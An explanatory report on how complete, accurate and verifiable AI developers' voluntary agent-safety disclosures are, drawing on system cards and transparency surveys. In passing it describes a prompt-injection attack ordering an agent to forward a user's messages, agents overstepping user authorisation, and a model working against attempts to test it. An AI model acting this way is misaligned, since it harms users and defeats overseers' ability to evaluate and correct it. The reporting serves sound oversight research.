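# How reliable are voluntary disclosures about AI agent safety practices?

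## What agent developers disclose and what makes a disclosure reliable

An AI agent is an AI system that plans and uses tools to take actions, such as browsing the web, running code or changing files, with limited human involvement. OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and many smaller companies sell agents that write software, fill in web forms, sort email and answer customers. These companies also publish documents about how they test their agents and what they do to prevent harm. A few laws now require some of this information, but much of it is voluntary disclosure, meaning that no law requires the developer to publish it. The developer chooses the tests, runs most of them and decides which results to publish. Customers, regulators and researchers must then judge how far to rely on these documents, usually without being able to repeat the tests.

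### Why the model is only part of an agent

An AI agent plans, acts, observes the result and adjusts, repeating these steps until it finishes the task or needs a human, whereas a chatbot only returns text for a person to act on. Anthropic's *Trustworthy agents in practice* gives the example of an agent that processes photos of receipts from a business trip. The agent transcribes each photo, finds the amount and vendor, picks a category and submits the claim through the company's expense system. If the system rejects a hotel bill for exceeding the nightly cap, the agent may ask whether to check the expense policy before trying again.

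The language model inside an agent produces only text. *Questionnaire Responses Do not Capture the Safety of AI Agents* (2026) explains that other software reads that text, picks out the commands and executes them. Engineers call this software the scaffold or harness. NIST, the US standards agency, defines an agent as at least one generative AI model plus scaffolding software that equips it with tools, in its *Request for Information Regarding Security Considerations for Artificial Intelligence Agents* (2026). Anthropic lists four components: the model, the harness, the tools and the environment in which the agent runs. The *Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI* (2026) from IMDA, Singapore's media and technology regulator, adds memory, access controls, human approvals, and logging and monitoring.

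Prompt injection shows how all of these affect safety. In this attack, someone hides instructions in an email or web page that the agent will process, for example an order to forward the user's last ten messages to a stranger. A well-trained model ignores most such instructions, but when one gets through, the outcome depends on the rest of the system. An agent that can only read a calendar is of little use to the attacker. If the agent can reach a payment system, its permissions determine whether money can leave without a person's approval. Anthropic lets users set each action to "always allow", "needs approval" or "block", so two customers running the same model can face quite different risks. Memory can prolong an attack, because an agent that saves a malicious instruction to a file may read it again next week. Without monitoring, the attack may go unnoticed.

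*Engineering and Governing the Agent Harness* (Liu, 2026) cites a measurement of how much the harness, the software around a model, affects capability. GPT-3.5, an old OpenAI model, rose from 48.1% to 95.1% on a coding test when developers wrapped it in an iterative loop, overtaking the stronger GPT-4 answering in one go. Safety results can also change while the model stays the same. An appendix to OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) covers "dots", always-on agents that run on GPT-6 Astra. OpenAI gave a dot a first task, a run of related tasks and then a final task, and checked whether it stayed within what the user had authorised. It overstepped moderately in 8.6% of samples with five tasks in between and in 19.7% with ten. Liu concludes that evaluators should test the model and the harness as a pair. *The 2025 AI Agent Index* (Staufer, Feng and colleagues, 2026), a survey of 30 agents,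 likewise traces safety-critical behaviour to planning, tools, memory and policies as well as to the model.

### The documents, their authors and their readers

The main disclosure document is the system card, a developer's report on the tests, risks and safeguards of a model or product. It grew out of the model card, a 2018 format that describes a single trained model's intended uses, measured performance and training data. Meta later formalised the system card, arguing that risk arises at the boundary of the whole system (*Blueprints of Trust*, 2025). The term is now also used for reports that are mainly about a model, such as Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Sonnet 5, which consists mainly of pre-deployment evaluations. In its public summary for Claude Haiku 5.5, Anthropic (2026) notes that its agent tests measure the model alone, without the extra safeguards in its products,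 unless marked otherwise. An agent-specific card, such as OpenAI's for ChatGPT agent, covers the agent as well as the model inside it, as does the dots appendix.

Safety frameworks such as OpenAI's Preparedness Framework and Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy set thresholds of dangerous capability in advance and tie safeguards to them. When OpenAI judged that GPT-6 Astra had reached the "Critical" level in cybersecurity, its framework required safeguards even for use inside the company. Vendors write trust-centre pages for corporate buyers and fill them with security certifications such as SOC 2 and ISO 27001. Unlike the claims in most system cards, these certifications are backed by an outside auditor, but the auditor examined how the company manages information security, not whether the agent will obey a malicious email. After an incident, the developer usually holds the logs, so it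 also writes the first report of what happened.

Developers' own staff write nearly all of these disclosures, sometimes with results from outside testers. The GPT-6 Astra card, for example, includes tests that OpenAI ran with Gray Swan, a security company. The public text is often based on a longer private one. OpenAI describes its account of the safeguards for dots as a public summary of an internal report, and withholds details that could help attackers. That reason is sensible, but withholding details also prevents outsiders from seeing all the evidence behind the decision to launch.

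Readers of disclosures want different things. *AI System Disclosures* (2024), from the US telecommunications agency NTIA, gathers comments on these needs. Hugging Face, a platform for sharing models, focused on prospective users, and Mozilla focused on regulators starting an investigation. Researchers at Berkeley objected that long disclosure cards were not serving users or the people whom AI systems affect. A buyer deciding whether to connect an agent to the company bank account needs to know the approval rules, while a researcher needs enough detail to rerun the test.

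### Completeness, accuracy and verifiability

A disclosure can be "reliable" in at least three senses. Completeness is the share of relevant items that the disclosure covers at all. Accuracy is whether its statements are true. Verifiability is whether an outsider could check them with the information and access available.

Quillpay, an invented agent, collects supplier invoices and pays them from a customer's bank account. Suppose a buyer needs to know ten things about it: the model, the tools, the permissions, the approval rule, the memory, the monitoring, the way to stop it, its results against prompt injection, any outside testing and any past incidents. Quillpay's maker could publish a document that covers all ten and says "a person approves every payment above €500". If the product skips that step when it pays invoices in a batch, the document is complete but inaccurate. A shorter document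 that correctly described only the model, the tools and the way to stop the agent would be accurate but only 30% complete.

Now suppose the maker covers all ten items truthfully and reports that 4 of 1,000 injection attempts succeeded. Nobody outside has the attack emails, the settings or the logs, so readers can't tell this true number from an invented one. The document is complete and accurate, but the claim is unverifiable. A claim can also be false but verifiable. Suppose the maker writes that Quillpay identifies itself to every supplier website it visits, when it actually poses as an ordinary Chrome browser. Any supplier with server logs can show that this is false.

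The three properties differ considerably in how hard they are to measure. A reader can check completeness against a list in an afternoon, though the score depends on who wrote the list, and an empty sentence can score the same as a detailed one. To assess verifiability, a reader has to work out what a check would require and whether anyone outside the developer could get it. Assessing accuracy requires a second source of information about the agent, and for most claims in most system cards, only the developer has one.

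### Five ways a disclosure can mislead

The simplest problem is that a disclosure can omit a topic without explaining why. If Quillpay's document has no section on prompt injection, the developer may have run no tests, or may have run them and disliked the results. NTIA makes the same complaint about AI documentation in general, saying that when each developer chooses what to include, readers struggle to "distinguish obfuscation from unknowns".

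Selective reporting of favourable results is harder to spot because every published number can be correct. Suppose a new version of Quillpay is no safer than the old one, and its maker runs 20 independent tests, each with a 5% chance of showing an improvement by luck. The chance that at least one test shows an improvement is 1 − 0.95²⁰, or about 64%. The maker can then publish only that result without stating anything false. Staufer, Reuel and colleagues (2025) warn in *Audit Cards* that even technically rigorous evaluations can mislead when developers report them selectively or obscurely, and that companies under evaluation have strong incentives to report them that way.

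A disclosure can contain false statements by mistake. OpenAI published the GPT-6 Astra card on September 3, 2026, and 19 days later revised the scores on a set of health tests that it had misconfigured. Readers know about the error because OpenAI found it and keeps a dated change log. A change log doesn't show errors that the developer misses or corrects without a note.

Vague statements can't be disproved, since no observation could show that a company lacks "robust safeguards". NTIA gives a milder example of vagueness from model documentation. Meta broke down the training data for LLaMA by source, with 67% from one web collection and 4.5% from GitHub, but described the data for LLaMA 2 as a "new mix of data from publicly available sources". The later description may be true, and it would pass a checklist item that asks whether the developer describes its training data.

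Finally, a developer can describe a version other than the one in use. This problem is acute for agents because they have many parts that change often. Versions can differ in their settings or their tools. Anthropic tested how often Claude Sonnet 5.5 acknowledges other points of view on political topics, and got 41.4% through its developer interface and 60.2% on claude.ai, where the model also receives standing instructions from Anthropic. OpenAI's card for ChatGPT agent gives the o3 model better scores on factual questions than o3's own card does, because this time o3 could browse the web. The mismatch can make a product look better or worse than it is. It can look worse, for example, when a developer tests a model without the safeguards that customers get.

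Disclosures also go out of date. OpenAI says that "system cards describe safety metrics at launch", as quoted in Tom's Guide's *OpenAI just published a new safety report on AI development*. OpenAI added GPT-6 Luna to the Astra card on September 22, 2026, and its *Deployment safety* page lists two further updates about that model from October alone. *Audit Cards* sensibly proposes that evaluators state in advance what would make a result obsolete, such as further training or a new system component.

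A test can also measure something other than how an agent behaves. *Questionnaire Responses Do not Capture the Safety of AI Agents* contrasts a plain prose prompt, telling the model that it works at an AI company and has come across an email about its own retirement, with the jumble of document fragments and chat messages that a scaffold would deliver. The model's response to the prose prompt is better evidence of how it answers such prompts than of what an agent would do.

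### Why medicine is a useful comparison

All of these except the false statement can mislead even when every published sentence is true. An outsider needs something besides the document to catch them, ideally a record of which tests the developer planned, which it ran, and on which version. No such record is in general use among AI developers. A safety framework comes closest because the developer writes it in advance, but it mostly commits the company to safeguards at certain thresholds, not to publishing a fixed list of results.

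A drug company that tests its own product is in much the same position as an agent developer, because it stands to gain from good results, holds the raw data and has a large say in what is published. So since around 2000, researchers, journals and governments have built up trial registries, which are public, time-stamped databases of trials' plans and, later, their results. The largest is the US government's ClinicalTrials.gov. Investigators enter the main outcome, the planned number of participants and the dates, ideally before the first patient enrols. If the main outcome in the registry is deaths after twelve months and the published article leads with hospital admissions after six, anyone can see the change. Making such a change without disclosing it is called outcome switching. Reporting guidelines are checklists of what a research report should contain. The best known, CONSORT, covers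 randomised trials and includes items such as how the investigators assigned patients to treatments and how many dropped out. Meta-research is the study of how researchers work and report. One of its standard methods is to compare a few hundred articles with the matching registry entries, or with the files that companies gave to regulators, and count the disagreements.

A registry helps only if investigators register early and someone later compares the plan with the published article. Even then, the comparison can reveal discrepancies but not whether the data are genuine. Drug trials are also an imperfect analogy for agent tests. A drug's molecule stays the same during a trial, while an agent may change every few weeks. Agent tests can take hours instead of years, so a developer can run many without outsiders knowing how many. That probably makes selective reporting easier in AI than in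 medicine.

Several kinds of evidence are available, and each is useful for a different question. Surveys of AI documents measure how complete the documents are, but not whether their contents are true. Attempts to check individual AI claims measure whether the claims can be verified. Incidents and outside reviews bear directly on accuracy, but they cover only cases where something went wrong or a company let reviewers in, so they cannot give a general error rate. Comparisons in medicine can give one for that field, because a second record exists to check disclosures against, but applying that rate to AI agents is a matter of judgement. Studies that compare completed checklists and signed statements with actual conduct show how reliable those assurances are. Randomised experiments are the best evidence on whether a measure improved reporting. Comparisons from before and after a new rule are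 less reliable, because other things change in the same years.

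## Surveys of what AI developers publish

Several research groups have measured how complete AI companies' documents are by counting how many items on a checklist the documents cover. One of these surveys, the AI Agent Index, is specifically about agents. The others score companies or models, so they are less direct evidence about agents, but some have run for longer and can be compared across years.

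### What is public about 30 leading agents

The 2025 AI Agent Index, by Staufer and colleagues, covers 30 agents chosen from 95 candidate products. Each could plan and act with little supervision, could be used without programming skills, and either attracted many searches or came from a large or prominent company. The team filled in 45 fields for each agent, 1,350 in total, on subjects from price and legal ownership to memory, approval rules and emergency stops. They used only public sources, such as product documentation, websites, papers and demos. They opened accounts to look at some products but did not test how any agent behaved. A second researcher reviewed every entry, and the team settled 37 discrepancies by discussion. Developers then had four weeks to correct the drafts. Only 23% replied, and the team received substantive comments on just 4 of the 30 agents.

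Eight of the 45 fields cover safety and evaluation: guardrails, sandboxing (running the agent in an isolated environment), the risks the developer assessed, internal safety results, outside testing, benchmark scores, bug bounties and known incidents. That makes 240 fields across the 30 agents, and Staufer and colleagues found no public information for 135 of them (56%). They found none for 92 of the 1,110 fields on other subjects (about 8%). Developers document what their agents do far more fully than how they test those agents. Twenty-five of the 30 agents had no public internal safety results, and 23 had no information about third-party testing.

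The 56% may slightly overstate the gap. One of the eight fields lists known incidents, and only eight agents had any, so the field may count as blank for agents with nothing to report. If it was blank for all 22 of the others, leaving it out would lower the share only to 54%.

Only four of the 30 agents had an agent-specific system card: ChatGPT Agent, OpenAI Codex, Claude Code and Google's Gemini 2.5 Computer Use. According to the summary on the AI Agent Index website, 13 of the 30 operate at frontier levels of autonomy, and only these four of the 13 have any published safety evaluation of the agent. Even four is generous, and the count depends on whether a section in a model's system card is enough. Annotators were supposed to ignore tests of the underlying model alone unless the developer put them in context, but the Claude Code entries on risks and on internal results both cite a section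 on agentic misuse in the system card for the model Claude Opus 4.5. In their case study of ChatGPT Agent, Staufer and colleagues count only two dedicated cards, those for ChatGPT Agent and Gemini 2.5 Computer Use.

The index describes the market as of December 31, 2025, and appears to be the latest edition. Developers have published more since then, including OpenAI's 2026 appendix on dots, so the count of four is probably too low now.

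### Differences between chat, browser and enterprise agents

Staufer and colleagues divided the products by how people use them. Chat agents, such as Claude Code, take instructions in a conversation. Browser agents operate web pages or a whole device, and enterprise platforms let businesses build agents for their own workflows.

| Type of agent | Products | Safety fields with no public information |
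|---|---|---|
| Chat | 12 | 42 of 96 (44%) |
| Browser | 5 | 24 of 40 (60%) |
| Enterprise | 13 | 69 of 104 (66%) |

The browser figure is based on five products, so one unusually open or secretive company could change it a lot. Disclosure also varies widely across the index. Claude Code was the only agent with information in all eight safety fields, while the agents from Manus and Moonshot AI each had information in one.

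Frontier AI companies account for much of the difference. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google already write system cards for their models, and they make several of the chat agents. Enterprise vendors mostly treat safety as data security and legal compliance. HubSpot, which sells marketing and sales software, lists certifications such as SOC 2 for its Breeze agents. It also reports that a security firm ran a penetration test, in which hired testers try to break in, but it does not give the method or the results. Seven of the 13 enterprise vendors describe guardrails that a customer can switch on, but do not describe any sandboxing or containment.

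This pattern is worrying because browser agents, and enterprise agents once a business has deployed them, run with the least human involvement. An enterprise agent may, for example, start work when an email arrives, with nobody watching. Perplexity's Comet, a browser agent at the top of the autonomy scale, had no published safety evaluation of its own. Twenty of the 30 agents have a documented way to pause or stop them, but four that can run autonomously do not: Alibaba's MobileAgent, HubSpot Breeze, IBM watsonx and n8n.

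### Whether companies are disclosing less

Both editions of the AI Agent Index found little public information about safety, but comparing their percentages can't show a trend. The first edition, by Casper and colleagues, documented 67 agents in less depth than the second and included many from university research groups, which were also more willing to reply. The second edition kept only nine of the original fields unchanged.

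A longer series covers foundation models, the large general-purpose models on which companies build their products. Wan, Klyman and colleagues (2025), in *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index*, scored 13 companies on 100 indicators of how they build a model, what the model is like and how people use it. The average score was 37 out of 100 in 2023, 58 in 2024 and 40.69 in 2025. The latest drop may partly reflect a change in the criteria. Stanford HAI's *Transparency in AI is on the Decline* (2025), the team's own article on the results, announces the drop in its headline and mentions the change in criteria only in the text.

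Much of the fall could come from changes to the survey. According to the project's website, Stanford CRFM's *The Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2025), this was the first edition to change the indicators, and the team deliberately made several of them harder to satisfy. In earlier editions, developers had to describe the measures they had taken against risks. Now they also have to show which measure addresses which risk. A company could therefore lose points even if it published the same information in both years.

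The set of companies changed as well. Alibaba (which scored 26), DeepSeek (32), Midjourney (14) and xAI (14) entered for the first time. Excluding them would raise the 2025 average to about 49 and halve the fall from 2024. Five of the 14 companies in the 2024 average had also dropped out.

The 2024 figure was unusually high for another reason. That year, the researchers asked companies to submit reports and let them disclose new information. They did so on 16.6 indicators on average, which explains much of the rise from 37 to 58. In 2025, only 30% of the companies contacted agreed to submit a report, down from 74%, and the researchers had to compile the information on six companies themselves. The scores therefore partly measure how much effort a company puts into the index. That effort is a form of voluntary disclosure, but a company can stop cooperating with the survey without removing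 anything from its own website.

Some of the decline is real. Nine companies were scored in both years, and all faced the same new indicators. Amazon lost 2 points and Anthropic 5, while Meta fell from 60 to 31 and Mistral from 55 to 18. IBM and Writer improved significantly. Harder indicators alone are unlikely to explain such different results. Other evidence of decline doesn't depend on scoring. Meta released no technical report for its Llama 4 model, Google published the documents for Gemini 2.5 late, and AI21 Labs stopped disclosing the computing power, energy use and carbon emissions of its training, which it had reported the year before. The 17-point drop is a poor estimate of how much disclosure declined, but these cases show that companies can stop making voluntary disclosures.

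Wan and colleagues published the study in a journal in 2026, but there seems to be no newer round of scoring. The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026), published in July, provides more recent evidence. The institute, a nonprofit that works on large-scale risks from technology, gathered evidence on nine companies up to June 3, 2026, and seven outside experts graded them from A to F. Anthropic got a C+, OpenAI and Google DeepMind a C, and xAI, DeepSeek and Mistral an F. Changes in its grades are easier to interpret because 35 of the 37 indicators came from the previous edition. Of the eight companies with earlier grades, four declined, three stayed level and only Meta improved.

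These grades measure more than disclosure, however. The experts judged the quality of safety practices and chose their own weights for the indicators. xAI, whose grade fell from a D, also failed to return the institute's survey this time, so its practices may have worsened less than its grade did. Two of the ten indicators under "Information Sharing" are whether a company completed that survey and whether it endorsed a 2025 call to prohibit superintelligence, so a company could lose credit on both even if it kept excellent records of its agent tests.

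### How the choice of questions changes the score

Two other 2026 surveys show how much an average score depends on what a survey covers. *MÖVE* (2026), a set of tests of language models for the German public sector, includes 21 documentation questions based on the EU's AI Act. The 39 models averaged 64.1%. *Silent Updates* (2026) scored nine providers on what they disclose about changes to a model after launch. The average was 44.4%.

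Meta's results differ even more. Its Llama 3.2 models scored 31 out of 42 (74%) in *MÖVE*, but Meta scored 31 out of 100 in the Foundation Model Transparency Index and came last in *Silent Updates*, with 8 out of 37. Part of the difference is that the transparency index covered Llama 4, the model without a technical report. The questions also differ, so a developer can do well on one list and badly on another. For example, Apertus 70B scored highest in *MÖVE*, with 38 out of 42. Its makers designed it with the AI Act in mind, and the Act's requirements are much the same as the items on *MÖVE*'s list.

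IBM's results show the risk of using scores for models to judge agents. IBM earned 95 points in the 2025 transparency index, the highest score in the index's history, partly because it gave enough detail for outsiders to replicate its training data. Yet its enterprise agent platform, watsonx, is one of the four products for which Staufer and colleagues found no documented stop option. Only one of the index's 100 indicators is specifically about agents, and it covers which communication protocols the model supports. A buyer would learn almost nothing from the total score about what an agent may do without approval.

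Wan and colleagues found that companies tend to publish evaluations of their models' capabilities and risks, but often with too little detail for anyone to repeat them. No company adequately disclosed how much its training data overlapped with its test questions. A model that has already seen the questions can score higher than its abilities warrant, and readers can't correct for this without knowing the overlap.

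Changes further along the supply chain can also make system cards out of date. *Silent Updates* covered seven hosts, companies that run other developers' models for customers. Six met three of the four criteria for transparency. The main weaknesses were incomplete information about upstream model changes and about quantization, which compresses a model so that it costs less to run. An agent company that rents a model through a host may not know that the model has changed.

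### Reasons for leaving things out

Developers have some good reasons not to publish, most clearly on the security of model weights. Weights are the numbers that make up a trained model, and a thief who copies them can run the model without the developer's safeguards. Between July 2023 and July 2024, 16 companies signed up to eight voluntary White House commitments, including outside testing and labelling AI-generated images. *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (Wang, Huang and colleagues, 2025) broke these into 30 yes-or-no indicators and looked for evidence in what the companies had published by the end of 2024. The average score was 52%, and OpenAI had the highest, 83%. On the security of model weights, the average was 17%, and 11 companies scored zero.

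The 11 companies that received these zeros did not necessarily break their commitments. As Wang and colleagues point out, only one of the eight commitments, on public reporting, required the companies to publish anything. A company may guard its weights well and say nothing about it for security reasons. It may also lack permission to reveal information it has shared with governments or other companies. Some signatories develop few models of their own, so a commitment to protect weights hardly applies to them.

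The need for secrecy is a weaker reason for disclosing nothing than for withholding details. Five companies published enough to score on weight security. A developer can state that it runs a programme to detect insider threats, one of the three indicators, without explaining how the programme works. Wang and colleagues argue that companies could probably disclose more without harming their finances, reputation or security. Similarly, a company that withholds the wording of an attack that still works on its agent could say whether an outside team tested the agent, or roughly how often the attacks succeeded.

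Agent companies that do not make their own models can also point, in their defence, to the system cards that OpenAI, Anthropic or Google has already written, since most products in the AI Agent Index run on GPT, Claude or Gemini models. Repeating all of those tests would be wasteful, and a small company may lack the access or expertise to repeat them. Nine of the 13 enterprise platforms let customers pick the model. Customers also choose the tools and permissions, so the vendor cannot test every agent that someone might build. Staufer and colleagues acknowledge that neither side fully controls or sees what the other contributes.

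That is a fair objection to demanding one safety score for an entire platform, but it doesn't justify relying on the model card alone, since the software around a model can change what an agent does. A vendor could test its default settings and most popular templates, and publish the results with a list of what it left out. Dependence on a model maker also doesn't explain why HubSpot withheld the results of a penetration test on its own product.

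The low response to the researchers may also be due to timing, since the four weeks for corrections ran from December 12 to January 11, across the Christmas holidays. Documents can be hard to find too, especially in other languages. Only one of the five agents from companies incorporated in China had a published safety framework. Staufer and colleagues had two native Chinese speakers check for documents in Mandarin, but caution that companies may follow standards without documenting this publicly.

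### What an empty or filled field means

The AI Agent Index writes "None" when its researchers confirmed that a practice was absent and "None found" when they found no public information about it. In the second case, the developer may have run no tests, kept the results private, or published them on a page the researchers missed. Wang and colleagues gave a zero in all of these cases. The Future of Life Institute acknowledges the same difficulty in telling poor transparency from poor practice.

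A company with impressive safety results usually has a commercial reason to publish them, so a buyer may reasonably be more suspicious when it publishes none. But the strength of that inference depends on whether customers ask for the results and whether publishing them carries risks, and the surveys measure neither. So the finding that 25 of 30 agents have no public internal safety results can't be used to estimate how many went untested.

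The AI Agent Index records what is public without grading its quality, so readers can easily overrate a filled field. Entries that contain information average 14 words, and HubSpot's mention of a penetration test would count as information just as a full report with methods and results would. The AI Safety Index uses experts to judge quality, but they also depend on what companies tell them. The institute that publishes it writes that it "must assume official reports are truthful" and calls this a significant limitation.

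Careful work by the researchers does not solve the problem either. The annotators of the AI Agent Index had discrepancies in only 37 of 1,350 fields, under 3%. This suggests that they recorded the public information consistently, but it is not evidence that the information is true, because two people who read the same false sentence will record the same thing.

In its entry for Claude Code, the index records Anthropic's statement that its web crawlers obey robots.txt, a file listing the pages on a website that automated visitors should avoid. The index also cites reports from journalists and website operators of very heavy crawling that, in some cases, appeared to ignore sites' preferences until new rules took effect. It counts the field as filled whether or not the statement is accurate. Outsiders could question the statement only because the crawlers left traces on other people's servers.

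## Tests of whether published AI safety claims can be checked

Most safety claims can't be checked against records on other people's servers, so readers have only the document and any data, code or model access the developer released with it. Two studies from 2026 graded whether that was enough to judge each claim in a set of AI documents.

### How many claims have enough support

In *From Claim to Check* (2026), Chaudhury audited 61 claims from 16 public documents by 12 model creators to see whether a reader could validate each claim using only the information that came with it. Chaudhury applied a six-field rubric for reproducibility and rated 21% of the claims (about 13) as directly verifiable. The others mostly failed because the wording was ambiguous, the description of the test was incomplete, or outsiders could not access the setting where the test ran.

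*From Claims to Compliance* (Mahule, 2026) graded 412 claims about safety, evaluation and alignment on a three-point scale aligned with OECD policy. The claims came from 68 model cards on Hugging Face and 24 reports from HELM, a Stanford project that runs the same tests on many models. The middle column below is the total minus the other two columns.

| Claims | Well supported | In between | Unsubstantiated |
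|---|---|---|---|
| All 412 | 38.1% | 41.8% | 20.1% |
| Safety claims only | 26.3% | 45.6% | 28.1% |

Mahule's higher overall figure is compatible with Chaudhury's, because a named benchmark and a table of results might count as good support without giving enough detail to rerun the test. The samples also differ. Hugging Face hosts cards from many kinds of developers, and the HELM reports come from outside evaluators, so Mahule's 38.1% is not an average for the system cards of leading companies. Neither study is specifically about agents.

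Both studies have a single author, and neither abstract identifies who graded the claims or reports whether a second grader agreed. The results depend heavily on where a grader draws the line between partial and good support. Mahule gives an interval of 33.5% to 42.8% around the overall figure, but this accounts only for sampling error. Chaudhury's sample of 61 claims is much smaller, and even if it were random, a 95% interval around the 21% would run from about 13% to 33%.

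Both figures measure whether claims can be checked, not how many are false. Outsiders can't use the published material to check the 79% of claims that failed Chaudhury's test, but many of those claims may be true. A well-supported claim can also be false, since a developer can fully describe a badly designed test.

Scores for completeness can be much higher. *AI Transparency Atlas* (Mamirov, Azmain and Wang, 2025) used the votes of three language models to rate whether public documentation covered each of 23 topics in detail, superficially or not at all. Anthropic, Microsoft and xAI scored about 80%, but documentation can earn full marks on this scale without giving outsiders enough information to repeat a test.

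Safety claims had weaker support than the rest of Mahule's sample. This fits the argument of Vishwarupe, Flechais and colleagues (2026), in *NeurIPS Should Require Reproducibility Standards for Frontier AI Safety Claims*, that the most consequential claims in AI safety are often the least reproducible. A standard image recognition test comes with code and a fixed set of test images, while a company may summarise an exercise on bioweapons risk in a few paragraphs. Vishwarupe and colleagues propose confidential review where publishing the test materials would be dangerous.

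### What it would take to repeat one result

OpenAI's 2025 card for GPT-5 includes "not_unsafe" scores, which measure how often the model avoided unsafe answers in each category of harmful request. According to Vishwarupe and colleagues, an outside researcher who wants to check claims of this type needs the prompts, the judging procedure, the scoring rubric and the exact version of the model.

Developers usually withhold their test prompts. OpenAI draws many of its tests from real conversations, which it could hardly publish without users' consent. A researcher could write new prompts, but if the score came out lower, OpenAI could reply that the new prompts were harder. The researcher also needs the judging procedure and rubric, because an answer that declines to write a threatening letter but describes what one might contain could pass under one rubric and fail under another.

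The researcher must also find the version of the model that was tested. *Silent Updates* (Abraham and Bucknall) uses GPT-5 as its example and points out that OpenAI's card calls the tested systems gpt-5-thinking and gpt-5-main, which are names for product lines that OpenAI can update. Customers can select dated snapshots, such as gpt-5-2025-08-07, through the API, the interface that other companies' software uses. The card does not specify which snapshot produced the scores.

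Even with all four items, the researcher might not have permission. Six of the nine developers in *Silent Updates* have terms of service that restrict, or could plausibly restrict, benchmarking. Cohere explicitly prohibits it, while OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Mistral and xAI restrict the use of their services for competing products. Anthropic enforced its clause in July 2025 by cutting off OpenAI's API access, and press reports listed benchmarking among Anthropic's concerns. A university researcher is probably at less risk than a rival company.

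To repeat a test of an agent, the researcher would also need the scaffold, which is the software around the model. *What Twelve LLM Agent Benchmark Papers Disclose About Themselves* (Moghadasi and Ghaderi, 2026) describes two reports that used different scaffolds with nominally the same model. Their scores on SWE-bench Verified, a test of fixing software bugs, differed by about ten points. After an afternoon of reading, Moghadasi and Ghaderi still couldn't tell which score to cite.

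They then audited 12 papers that introduced well-known benchmarks. They checked whether each paper disclosed the benchmark and grader, the harness, the model settings, the cost, and the reasons for failures, giving 1 for full disclosure of an item and 0.5 for partial disclosure. The eight papers on agent benchmarks averaged 0.38. The four papers on simpler tests, in which a model only answers questions or writes short programs, averaged 0.66. None of the eight agent papers reported the cost of running the model, and none fully specified the software environment, so a later researcher can't be sure of rebuilding it.

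A single auditor did the scoring, and Moghadasi and Ghaderi acknowledge that another could reasonably disagree. For example, the auditor marked the harness details in the original SWE-bench paper as absent, though "not applicable" was also defensible. Still, academics who publish a benchmark generally want other people to use it, so their papers' low scores suggest that commercial secrecy is not the only reason agent tests are hard to repeat.

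Companies may also use the same word for different measurements. *Transparency Disclosures for Chain-of-Thought Monitorability* (2026) covers one safeguard for agents, a monitor that reads the model's written reasoning for signs of misbehaviour. Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI have all published results on how well it works. But Anthropic defines and measures some key concepts differently, so a buyer can't simply rank the companies by their scores.

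### Simula's review of an Anthropic system card

Researchers at Simula, a Norwegian research institute, examined Anthropic's system card for Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 in detail and compared it with four earlier Anthropic cards and with cards from OpenAI and Google. *CAISS analysis of Anthropics system card for Fable 5 and Mythos 5* (2026) summarises the comparison. Fable 5 and Mythos 5 are the same underlying model. Fable 5 is for general use and has extra safeguards, while Mythos 5 lacks some of these and is available only to vetted partners. The researchers reviewed the documents and did not test the models.

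Its main finding is that outsiders cannot reproduce several of the strongest benchmark results. Some depend on Anthropic's internal test software or proprietary methods, and others require large computing budgets or settings that the public API does not offer. When Simula published its summary, outsiders could not run any tests because Anthropic had shut both models down worldwide in response to a US export-control order.

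Simula is more critical of how Anthropic presented bad news. The UK AI Security Institute had found Mythos 5 about seven times more likely than older versions to compromise safety research tasks, which Simula describes as the model working against attempts to test it. Simula also points to weaker resistance to prompt injection and worse handling of self-harm. Anthropic reported all of this in the card, but, in Simula's words, "quietly beneath a reassuring headline".

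The card's executive summary supports this criticism only in part. Anthropic mentions "some regressions" in responses to users who discuss suicide and self-harm. On attacks against agents, it describes Mythos 5 as broadly comparable to two recent models, with scores between theirs on coding and computer-use tests. It also highlights a record result on a prompt injection benchmark from Gray Swan. A score between those of two earlier models is worse than the better one, so "comparable" and "less effective" can both fairly describe the same numbers.

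The criticism is most convincing for the safety research result. In the summary, Anthropic calls Mythos 5's behaviour "roughly comparable" to that of Claude Opus 4.8 and leaves out the sevenfold increase. How alarming that increase is depends on the starting rate, and Simula's article gives only the ratio. A rise from 0.1% to 0.7% of tasks would be less worrying than one from 10% to 70%.

Simula also objected to a covert safeguard. In the first version of the card, dated June 9, 2026, Anthropic disclosed that it had limited Fable 5's usefulness for developing frontier language models, and that the limits "will not be visible to the user". Anyone who tested the model on such work without reading the card could have unknowingly measured a weakened version. Two days later, Anthropic replaced the hidden limits with a switch to an Opus model and recorded this in the card's change log. Its apps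 notify the user of the switch. Anthropic at least described the safeguard accurately in both versions.

Simula found that Anthropic gives more information than OpenAI or Google about how its models compare with competitors' and about contamination, which occurs when test questions get into the training data. However, Anthropic had stopped disclosing certain details about contamination. The researchers found similar regressions in OpenAI's documentation for GPT-5.5, and say that results outsiders can't reproduce are common across the industry. Anthropic does not appear to have published a reply.

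### Whether the tested system is the one in use

Fable 5's safeguards also make it harder to know which model an outsider has tested. When the safeguards detect a high-risk topic, Anthropic's apps pass the request to Opus 4.8. *Claude Fable 5's Benchmark Problems* (2026) reports that Claude Code recorded the switch in a separate log entry rather than in the answer, so evaluators had to search the logs to find out which model had done each task. Through the API, they got a refusal instead and had to either count it as a failure or retry with Opus 4.8, so two careful evaluators could publish different scores for Fable 5.

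A broader review, *The Model You Evaluated Is Not the Model Being Served* (2026), looked at the public documentation of seven model developers and six hosting companies. To meet its standard, a provider had to identify the version it had evaluated, let API users see which version was serving them, and explain which changes in behaviour would lead to new tests or narrow its earlier safety claims. None of the 13 did all three.

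In *Silent Updates*, Abraham and Bucknall reached a similar result for nine developers, although the two samples probably overlap. Seven of the nine publish numerical safety results, but none offers a way to confirm that the system behind the API is the one it evaluated. Anthropic came closest because it names a fixed snapshot, though some of its dangerous-capability scores for Claude Opus 4.7 are the highest from several internal versions, including some without safeguards.

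The 13-provider review also includes four small experiments on live systems. One examined replies that steer a user away from a harmful request without refusing it, which a test that counts only refusals would miss. Another compared DeepSeek V3 across different endpoints, the addresses through which customers reach a model. A third compared languages within a single deployment, and the last repeated queries over 30 days with settings meant to remove randomness. The experiments showed that behaviour can vary with the type of response, the endpoint, the language and the date.

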